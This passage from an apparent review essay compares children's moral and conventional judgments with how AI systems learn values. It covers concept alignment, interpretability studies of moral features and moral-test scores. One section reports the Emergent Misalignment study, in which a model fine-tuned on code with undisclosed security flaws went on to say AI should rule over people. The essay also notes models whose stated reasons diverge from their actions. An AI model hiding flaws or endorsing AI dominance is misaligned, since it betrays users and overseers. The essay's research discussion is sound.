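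Children sometimes protested as soon as Bilbo said he would rather tear up the picture, but hardly ever when he said he would rather not play. They still objected when he went on to tear it, even though he was doing exactly what he had said he would do, so they weren't protesting only because his words and actions didn't match. When children objected to someone who had left the game, they seemed to mind more if he put the paper in the wrong box than if he tore it, though this difference was not reliable. Josephs and Rakoczy suggest that the children thought he was free to leave but shouldn't misuse the game's materials.

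Games are also the easiest conventions to leave. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules that define a game aren't social norms at all. Someone who moves a bishop like a rook isn't playing chess, but he hasn't broken any norm outside the game. A man who wears swimming trunks to a funeral can't escape blame by announcing that he has opted out of the dress code. Josephs and Rakoczy themselves say that researchers should test funeral dress. Until they do, the experiment shows only that 3-year-olds know they can leave a game, not that they know they can set aside a custom.

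Children's explanations to one another also separate the two kinds of rule. In *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* (2018), pairs of 3- and 5-year-olds had to identify and punish someone who had broken a rule. When he had put a yellow toy in the wrong box, they mostly cited the rule, as in "He must put yellow toys in the yellow box". When he had stolen something, they mostly just said "He stole". The researchers think the children assumed their partner already knew that stealing was wrong. The word "stole" may partly explain the difference, because, like "lied", it implies that the act was wrong, while "He put it in the green box" does not. Even so, the 3-year-olds seem to have known that they needed to mention the rule when complaining about the misplaced toy, but not when complaining about the theft.

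Most of these studies tested each child once. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances from 2.5 to 3.5* reports on 93 children whom researchers in Munich tested at both ages. The children watched puppets hurt someone, destroy property or sort objects wrongly, and the researchers recorded whether the children protested and whether they called the act acceptable. At two and a half, children's judgments of the moral offences (hurting someone and destroying property) were closely related to their judgments of the wrong sorting, with a correlation of 0.78. A year later, the correlation was 0.30.

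This looks like the differentiation that Piaget expected, but many years earlier. It may also reflect how toddlers answer questions. A 2-year-old who says "not okay" to everything will seem to judge all offences alike, whatever she thinks of them. Children's protests may be more informative. Those who protested more about moral offences at two and a half tended to do so a year later, while protest about conventional offences was much less stable. That would make sense if children have a lasting concern about harm, while their concern about a sorting rule depends on the game. But their early judgments of conventional offences also predicted their later moral judgments fairly strongly (standardised coefficient 0.48), which domain theory gives no obvious reason to expect. Learning that some things are "not how we do it" may help a child to express moral objections, or the children who followed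 the sorting game best may have been quicker to understand the later questions.

### Conventions with reasons behind them

Researchers have mostly used rules with no purpose outside the game, such as which box takes the yellow toys. Everyday conventions usually do have a wider purpose. Dahl and Waltzer (2019) argue in *Constraints on Conventions* that other concerns limit which conventions people will accept. Children's and adults' judgments therefore don't always fit the usual description of conventions about eating, dress, speech and play, which is that people can change them by authority or consensus. A school could change its uniform from blue to green, for example, but pupils would object on grounds of health or fairness if it required sandals in the snow or a special badge for children from poor families. If Dahl and Waltzer are right, it is hard to find any everyday rule that is purely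 conventional.

This would explain why a child might let a teacher permit pajamas but not spitting, and why Dahl and Kim found that preschoolers put making a mess in a category of its own. Children also consider what a rule is for. In *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment*, Bregant (2018) told children about a teacher's rule meant to keep books from getting dirty. The children were more lenient towards someone who broke the rule without undermining its purpose. A child who judges this way bases her objection on what she believes breaking the rule will do, so she treats the rule as neither sacred nor arbitrary.

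An offender's state of mind matters more in judging moral offences than conventional ones. Giffin and Lombrozo gave 240 American adults one story each (*An Actor's Knowledge and Intent Are More Important in Evaluating Moral Transgressions Than Conventional Transgressions*, 2018). In one, a boy goes to baseball practice in a shirt without the school logo, first by mistake and then, in a changed version, on purpose. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated a conventional offence 2.11 points worse when it was done knowingly, and a moral offence 3.01 points worse. They also added 1.45 hours of school service for a knowing conventional offence and 2.68 hours for a moral one.

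Giffin and Lombrozo explain the gap by what a person intends when breaking each kind of rule. Someone who knowingly hits a classmate means to hurt him, while a boy who knowingly wears the wrong shirt means only to wear that shirt. Young children may judge in a similar way. In another of Josephs and Rakoczy's studies, preschoolers stopped criticising a puppet for a moral offence it couldn't help, but still criticised it for a conventional one.

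In their last experiment, Giffin and Lombrozo found that the effect depended on whether the rule-breaker *believed* the rule was arbitrary, whether or not it was. So where people draw the line between the two kinds of rule depends on what they believe. If a school bans nuts, a boy who doesn't know about allergies may think the teacher can lift the ban, like the rule about pajamas. Once he learns that the ban protects children with allergies, he has reason to follow it whatever the teacher says.

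A sharp divide between moral and conventional rules is therefore hard to defend, since a child who learns more can come to see a conventional rule as moral, or the reverse. A divide between two kinds of reason is easier to defend. By age 3, children seem to treat "it hurts" and "that's not how the game goes" differently, and a rule can rest on either or both. Domain theorists can accept this, since they already think that people coordinate several concerns in one judgment. But researchers can't sort rules into the two domains in advance and expect children of every age to agree.

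Turiel's interviews show that children's idea of a convention changes as they get older, but not whether their concern for respect changes too. A 13-year-old who calls her teacher by her first name and a 15-year-old who insists on "Mrs Jones" may both want to treat teachers with respect, and disagree about whether a title has anything to do with it. Or the younger one may not care about respecting teachers at all. To find out, a researcher would have to ask her about a teacher who was hurt when a student used a title or left it out.

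## What this suggests for value concepts in learning systems

Developers of artificial learning systems want a system to keep certain concerns, such as not hurting people, while its beliefs about the world change. Children seem to do something like this. But researchers who study such systems rarely write about children, so most comparisons between the two are inferences. A machine that gives the same answer as a child may also have reached it quite differently.

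### A value whose terms disappear

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal may refer to things the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent must resolve it before it can plan again.

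Suppose an engineer builds a machine with the Florentine experimenters' single notion of degree of heat, and tells it to keep the degree of heat in a storeroom low. Later the machine adopts modern physics, which distinguishes heat from temperature. A bath of warm water holds more heat than a cup of boiling water, but the cup has the higher temperature, so the old goal doesn't determine which to take out first.

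De Blanc's remedy is to match the two models by how they behave. He treats each model as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and looks for the correspondence that makes the new states behave most like the old ones. The agent then values a new state by averaging the values of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by probability. If a new state matches an old one worth 10 with probability 0.7 and an old one worth 0 with probability 0.3, it is worth 7.

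A child whose idea of death changes faces only a mild version of this problem, because people and cold are still part of her new picture of the world. The girl who loses her faith comes closer to a crisis if "right" meant "what God commands" to her. But children's concerns seem to have several sources, such as other people's tears and the memory of their own pain, so losing one theory doesn't leave them with nothing to care about. Developers might want a system's goals to have several sources too.

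Matching by behaviour doesn't guarantee a good result. Adults are more likely than children to class a pig as food. A machine that adopted new categories and reclassified pigs might stop giving weight to their pain, without having learned anything about pigs that justified the change.

### Sharing concepts before sharing values

Sunayana Rane and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that a machine can't learn what people value without learning which concepts they use. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what someone does and infers what she wants. If the machine assumes the wrong concepts, it makes systematic mistakes about her values. Rane and colleagues propose that the machine should infer her concepts and values together, and they report an experiment in which people also took an agent's concepts into account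 when explaining its actions.

Suppose a machine observes Barbara Dosher's son, who looks after baby birds but steps over small worms. If it assumes he has the adult concept *baby*, it will infer that he cares about young birds but not young worms. He may instead care about all babies but not think a short worm is one.

The research on lying raises a similar problem. Many young children call an honest mistake a lie without blaming the speaker, so a machine that learned their values from how they use the word would get them wrong. But the research also complicates the claim that shared concepts are a prerequisite for shared values, because these children shared an adult concern about blame before they had the adult concept of a lie. Rane and colleagues are right that an observer has to know a child's concepts to infer her values, but it doesn't follow that a learner must master every adult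 concept before sharing adult values.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

Adults seldom tell children exactly which acts a rule covers, so a child has to work it out from being told "no" when she does something wrong. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols et al., 2016) treats this as Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with several possible rules and becomes more confident in those that best predict what she hears. The paper aims to explain why people often judge what someone does more strictly than what she allows to happen.

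Suppose a girl's father scolds her three times for dropping litter. The rule might be "don't drop litter", which forbids, say, 4 kinds of event, or "don't let there be litter", which forbids those 4 and another 4 in which she fails to pick up what somebody else dropped. If each scolding is a random pick from the events the rule forbids, each kind of event she was scolded for had a 1 in 4 chance of being picked under the narrow rule and a 1 in 8 chance under the broad one.

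| Scoldings, all for dropping litter | Chance under the narrow rule | Chance under the broad rule | How many times likelier under the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/512 | 2³ = 8 |

This is the size principle. When two rules both fit the examples, the examples favour the smaller one, and more strongly as they accumulate. If the girl first thought the broad rule three times as likely as the narrow one, three scoldings would shift her odds to 8 to 3 in favour of the narrow rule. A single scolding for leaving a stranger's crisp packet on the grass would rule out the narrow rule.

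Nichols and colleagues found that, in recorded conversations with young children, adults mostly corrected things the children had done, not things they had allowed to happen. Such examples would teach a narrow rule against doing something. The researchers also showed adults violations of made-up rules, and the participants' conclusions about how far each rule extended fitted the principle that narrow examples suggest a narrow rule. So a learner could come to distinguish doing from allowing without an inborn moral grammar.

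The calculation assumes that scoldings are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If the girl's father notices only dropped litter, whichever rule he has in mind, then his silence about other people's litter is no evidence for either rule. Both rules then predict the three scoldings equally well, the last column contains only 1s, and the scoldings give her no reason to change her starting opinion.

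The account also has a more basic limit. Like the model that learned "grandma", it describes how a learner finds out what a word or rule covers, but it doesn't explain why the girl minds breaking the rule once she knows it. In *Norms with Feeling*, Nichols used emotion to explain that, and a machine that infers rules has no obvious equivalent.

### Do language models treat moral rules differently?

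People ask language models about morals more often than they ask any other learning system. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers call this stage pretraining and its result a base model. They usually train the base model further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of.

A direct test would ask a model Turiel's questions about whether an act would still be wrong if it were permitted or done somewhere else. Two studies from 2026 instead use his distinction to look inside models for a difference between moral rules and other rules.

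Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They gave each model short stories about five kinds of moral concern taken from Haidt's work: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A control set, based on Turiel's theory, described breaches of convention. The average difference in a model's internal activity between two sets of stories defines a direction, and the researchers measured how far along such directions Reddit posts fell, using posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven base models, the posts for each concern differed from the conventional baseline by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped a good deal. Yu and colleagues conclude that models acquire separate moral concepts from text alone.

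Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite result. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involved a moral standard, and others involved prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose checked the pairs, and 227 passed. The researchers then studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, in 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They copied a head's output from one phrase of a pair into the other and recorded how much the model's verdict changed.

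The ten heads in each model that mattered most for moral verdicts mattered about as much for verdicts about manners or prudence. Their share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing these heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The same heads also mattered to a similar degree for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody is to blame.

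Yet the models could tell the standards apart. When the prompt asked what a phrase was "a matter of", every model rated the annotators' standard the most probable of five between 81% and 92% of the time. The two studies are compatible because a model can represent that a text is about loyalty, or about table manners, and still use one general mechanism to produce "good" or "bad". Liga and colleagues found that information about which standard a text involves contributes only slightly to the verdict. In seven of the eight models, removing that information weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%.

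Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured how much moral concerns have in common inside three smaller open models, OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE. For each of six concerns, he looked for the direction that best separates sentences about that concern from neutral sentences. He then compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The average was 0.26 for the moral concerns and 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the concerns are distinct but related. He warns that they might share emotional weight and not anything specifically moral, and he had only 32 pairs of sentences for each concern.

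The separate directions that Yu and colleagues found don't settle whether morality has several foundations, as Haidt holds, or all comes down to harm, as Schein and Gray hold, though Yu and colleagues take them as support for Haidt. Stories about betrayal and desecration use different words and describe different scenes, so a model that processes text well will distinguish them whether or not harm is what makes both wrong. Liga and colleagues' result looks more like Sripada and Stich's single store of norms, but it doesn't refute Turiel, and they take no side. A child may use one general capacity to call things bad and still have different grounds for objecting to hitting and to wearing pajamas to school. Turiel's distinction depends on whether permission removes those grounds, and neither study varied permission or place.

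### Fluent reasons

Researchers have also given language models the Defining Issues Test, which is built on Kohlberg's stages. It presents a dilemma, such as Heinz's, with 12 considerations and asks the test-taker to rank the four that matter most. A consideration from Stage 5 or 6 earns 4 points if ranked first, 3 if ranked second, and so on, and the total is multiplied by 10. In 2023, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues found in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* that GPT-3 did no better than random answers, while GPT-4 scored like a typical graduate student. On two of the nine dilemmas, however, no model beat chance.

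These scores are now dated, and later work makes them look less like moral growth. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such testing, notes that high scores drop substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt, as one would expect if a model were matching the form of a good answer. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of Stages 5 and 6, regardless of their size or the prompt, whereas few of Kohlberg's Chicago boys got past Stage 4 in two decades. Some models gave reasons that didn't match the action they chose. The study suggests that training has given the models the rhetoric of mature reasoning without the development behind it, which it calls moral ventriloquism. It presents this explanation as an inference from a correlation.

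Children often judge better than they can explain, so Kohlberg's interview, which relied on their explanations, underestimated them. Models explain themselves well, so a similar test may make them look more capable than their choices warrant.

### Changing the facts, the wording or the training

Applying Wainryb's method to a model would mean changing a fact in a story and checking whether the model's verdict changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sets up a test of this kind, Contextual MoralChoice. Each scenario offers an action that breaks a rule, and the researchers edit the description in one of several ways. They spell out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, describe the victim's suffering vividly (terrified screams, for example), or make the person who would benefit someone close.

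Spelling out the harm gives the model an informational assumption it may have lacked, but adding screams gives it little new information if the story already says that the victim is in agony. A model whose verdicts changed with the first edit but not the second would be responding to facts, while one whose verdicts changed equally with both might be responding to the tone of the text. People respond to tone as well, so a child would be unlikely to give perfect results.

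Researchers need to know how much a model's answers vary under trivial changes to the prompt before they interpret such shifts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgments, and concluded that earlier claims about those judgments don't hold. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey many similar cases, in which models contradict themselves after slight rewording and further training can make the problem worse. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the values associated with a model's verdicts change with the language of the prompt and only partly match those of the people who speak it. This variation occurs within a single model, unlike the disagreement between Haidt's groups in Recife and Philadelphia.

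Further training can also change a model's concepts. Yu and colleagues compared each base model with its further-trained version. In Llama-3.1-8B, stories about care became more distinct from conventional ones (by 0.35 on their measure), as did stories about sanctity in Mistral-7B (by 0.25). In Qwen2.5-7B, all five concerns became less distinct. The researchers conclude that further training rearranges what pretraining built rather than creating it, and that the way it does this depends on the developer's methods. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models' answers to a moral questionnaire differ from those of a representative sample of people, and that the gap grows as models become more capable. Knowing more does not seem to bring a model's stated values closer to the average person's. It might even widen the gap, if more capable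 models apply ordinary concerns to facts that most people don't know, though other differences in their training could also explain it.

Training on material that has nothing to do with ethics can change the values a model expresses. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains a security flaw without mentioning it. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that artificial intelligence should rule over people. The original model never did.

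The size principle doesn't rule out this result, even though all six thousand examples were bad code and none were bad advice. The principle would strongly favour "write flawed code" over "be malicious" if the examples were a random sample of malicious acts. But every prompt asked for code, and both rules predict flawed code in response to such a prompt. The learner is in the position of the girl whose father notices only dropped litter. The evidence fits both rules equally well, so the result depends on which one the training reaches more easily. This is an inference, which Betley's experiment was not designed to test.

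Another part of the experiment partly supports this. When the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not become malicious elsewhere. Older children judge a broken mirror differently if the boy was aiming at the toy box, and the lesson the model drew also depended on the purpose as well as the result. Researchers have mostly changed children's judgments one act at a time, so we can't tell from their work whether a bad lesson about one thing would spread as widely in a child.

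### What developers could test

The research on children suggests a few checks. To see whether a system's judgments follow the facts, a developer could write several versions of one story, such as the toy model's nut biscuit example, mixing changes that should affect the judgment with changes that shouldn't.

| Change to the story | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|
| The classmate turns out not to be allergic | It should soften |
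| The boy didn't know about the allergy | He should get less blame, but the act should remain dangerous |
| The teacher said he could share it | It should stay, unless the teacher knew it was safe |
| It happens in another country | It should stay |
| The answers are labelled (A) and (B) | It should stay |

The last row is a control. If relabelling shifts the verdict as much as curing the allergy does, the results in the other rows can't be interpreted. Repeating the set with pajamas, where the third and fourth changes should matter, would amount to Turiel's interview.

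A developer should also test for a concern without naming it. Liga and colleagues found that the internal features researchers might take for moral ones mostly respond to the word "morally" at the end of a prompt. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people call a norm moral partly to claim that it should take precedence over others. So, as with children, it makes sense to ask whether Tom deserves blame for sending his sister to the wrong cupboard before asking whether he lied. It is even better to watch what a system does when it has a task to finish. The 3-year-olds in Boston said they should give away half their stickers but kept most of them, and some of the models in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

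Finally, developers could teach rules together with their reasons. Betley's security class is some evidence that this changes what a model learns. A system that has learned that a school bans nuts because of allergies can infer that the ban covers nut oil and serves no purpose on a day when the allergic child is away. Children reason this way when they excuse someone who broke the rule meant to keep books clean but didn't dirty any.

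Teaching values through reasons has a drawback, though. A system that refuses to do something only because it believes the act is harmful will do it once someone convinces it otherwise, just as the boy who thinks pork makes people ill gives in when the doctor says it's safe. This is usually good in children, since doctors are usually right, but a widely used system will also hear from people who lie to it about what is safe. For a few grave matters, developers may prefer a commitment like the other boy's, which doesn't depend on winning the argument about the facts. The effect of giving reasons may also fade, since Rottman's seven-year-olds lost the extra effect of reasons about harm within three months.

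### Where the comparison misleads

A girl who sees a boy knocked off a swing knows what it is like to fall. She has cried and been hungry, has friends who will stop playing if she cheats, and meets the same people every day for years. A language model learns passively from text instead of through experience, and Song and colleagues cite this difference as one explanation for models' unreliable reasoning.

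Piaget would have emphasized the role of friends, since he thought children learn from their equals that rules are agreements. Further training is more like what he called unilateral respect, because developers correct the model and it doesn't correct them, though this is only an analogy.

The text itself is a larger problem, because it already contains adults' judgments. An early study, *Comparing Machines and Children* (Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues, 2023), illustrates this. It turned classic experiments on children into written questions for Google's LaMDA, changing names and details so that the model couldn't simply recite the published versions. Out of 5, LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding, 2.86 on theory of mind and 1.34 on causal reasoning. It scored a perfect 5 on the helper and hinderer task, always preferring the helper, but the babies in the ManyBabies project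 showed no such preference.

Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the core of moral understanding may be something one can discover through language. But a model could also have learned that people praise helpers simply because so many people have written it down, and LaMDA's other scores fit this explanation. In children, judging an act well goes together with working out what people believe and what causes what. LaMDA judged acts well but showed little ability to do either, and it sometimes offered to pick up things that a person had dropped on purpose. Newer models do much better at standard theory-of-mind tests, though Song and colleagues report that small changes to the tests still cause errors.

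The best-known question in this literature, whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, is less informative when put to a language model. When a 4-year-old insists that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, her answer is informative because she probably isn't repeating the teacher. A model that gives the same answer may be repeating thousands of adults who have written the same thing. Asking about invented acts, like the aliens' blue water, would help, but any reason a model gives for condemning them will still come from sentences about people. It also doesn't make sense to look for a model's moral age, because pretraining mixes nursery rhymes with law reports in an order that doesn't resemble growing up.

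Changing one fact and asking again is less vulnerable to these objections than the rest, because it doesn't require the learner to resemble a child. It shows which inputs a verdict depends on. For a child, that is good evidence of what she cares about, because other signs, such as whether she cries, already suggest that she cares about something. A language model's steady response to harm does not by itself show that anything in the model cares about harm, and neither Turiel's interview nor Wainryb's stories were designed to test that.
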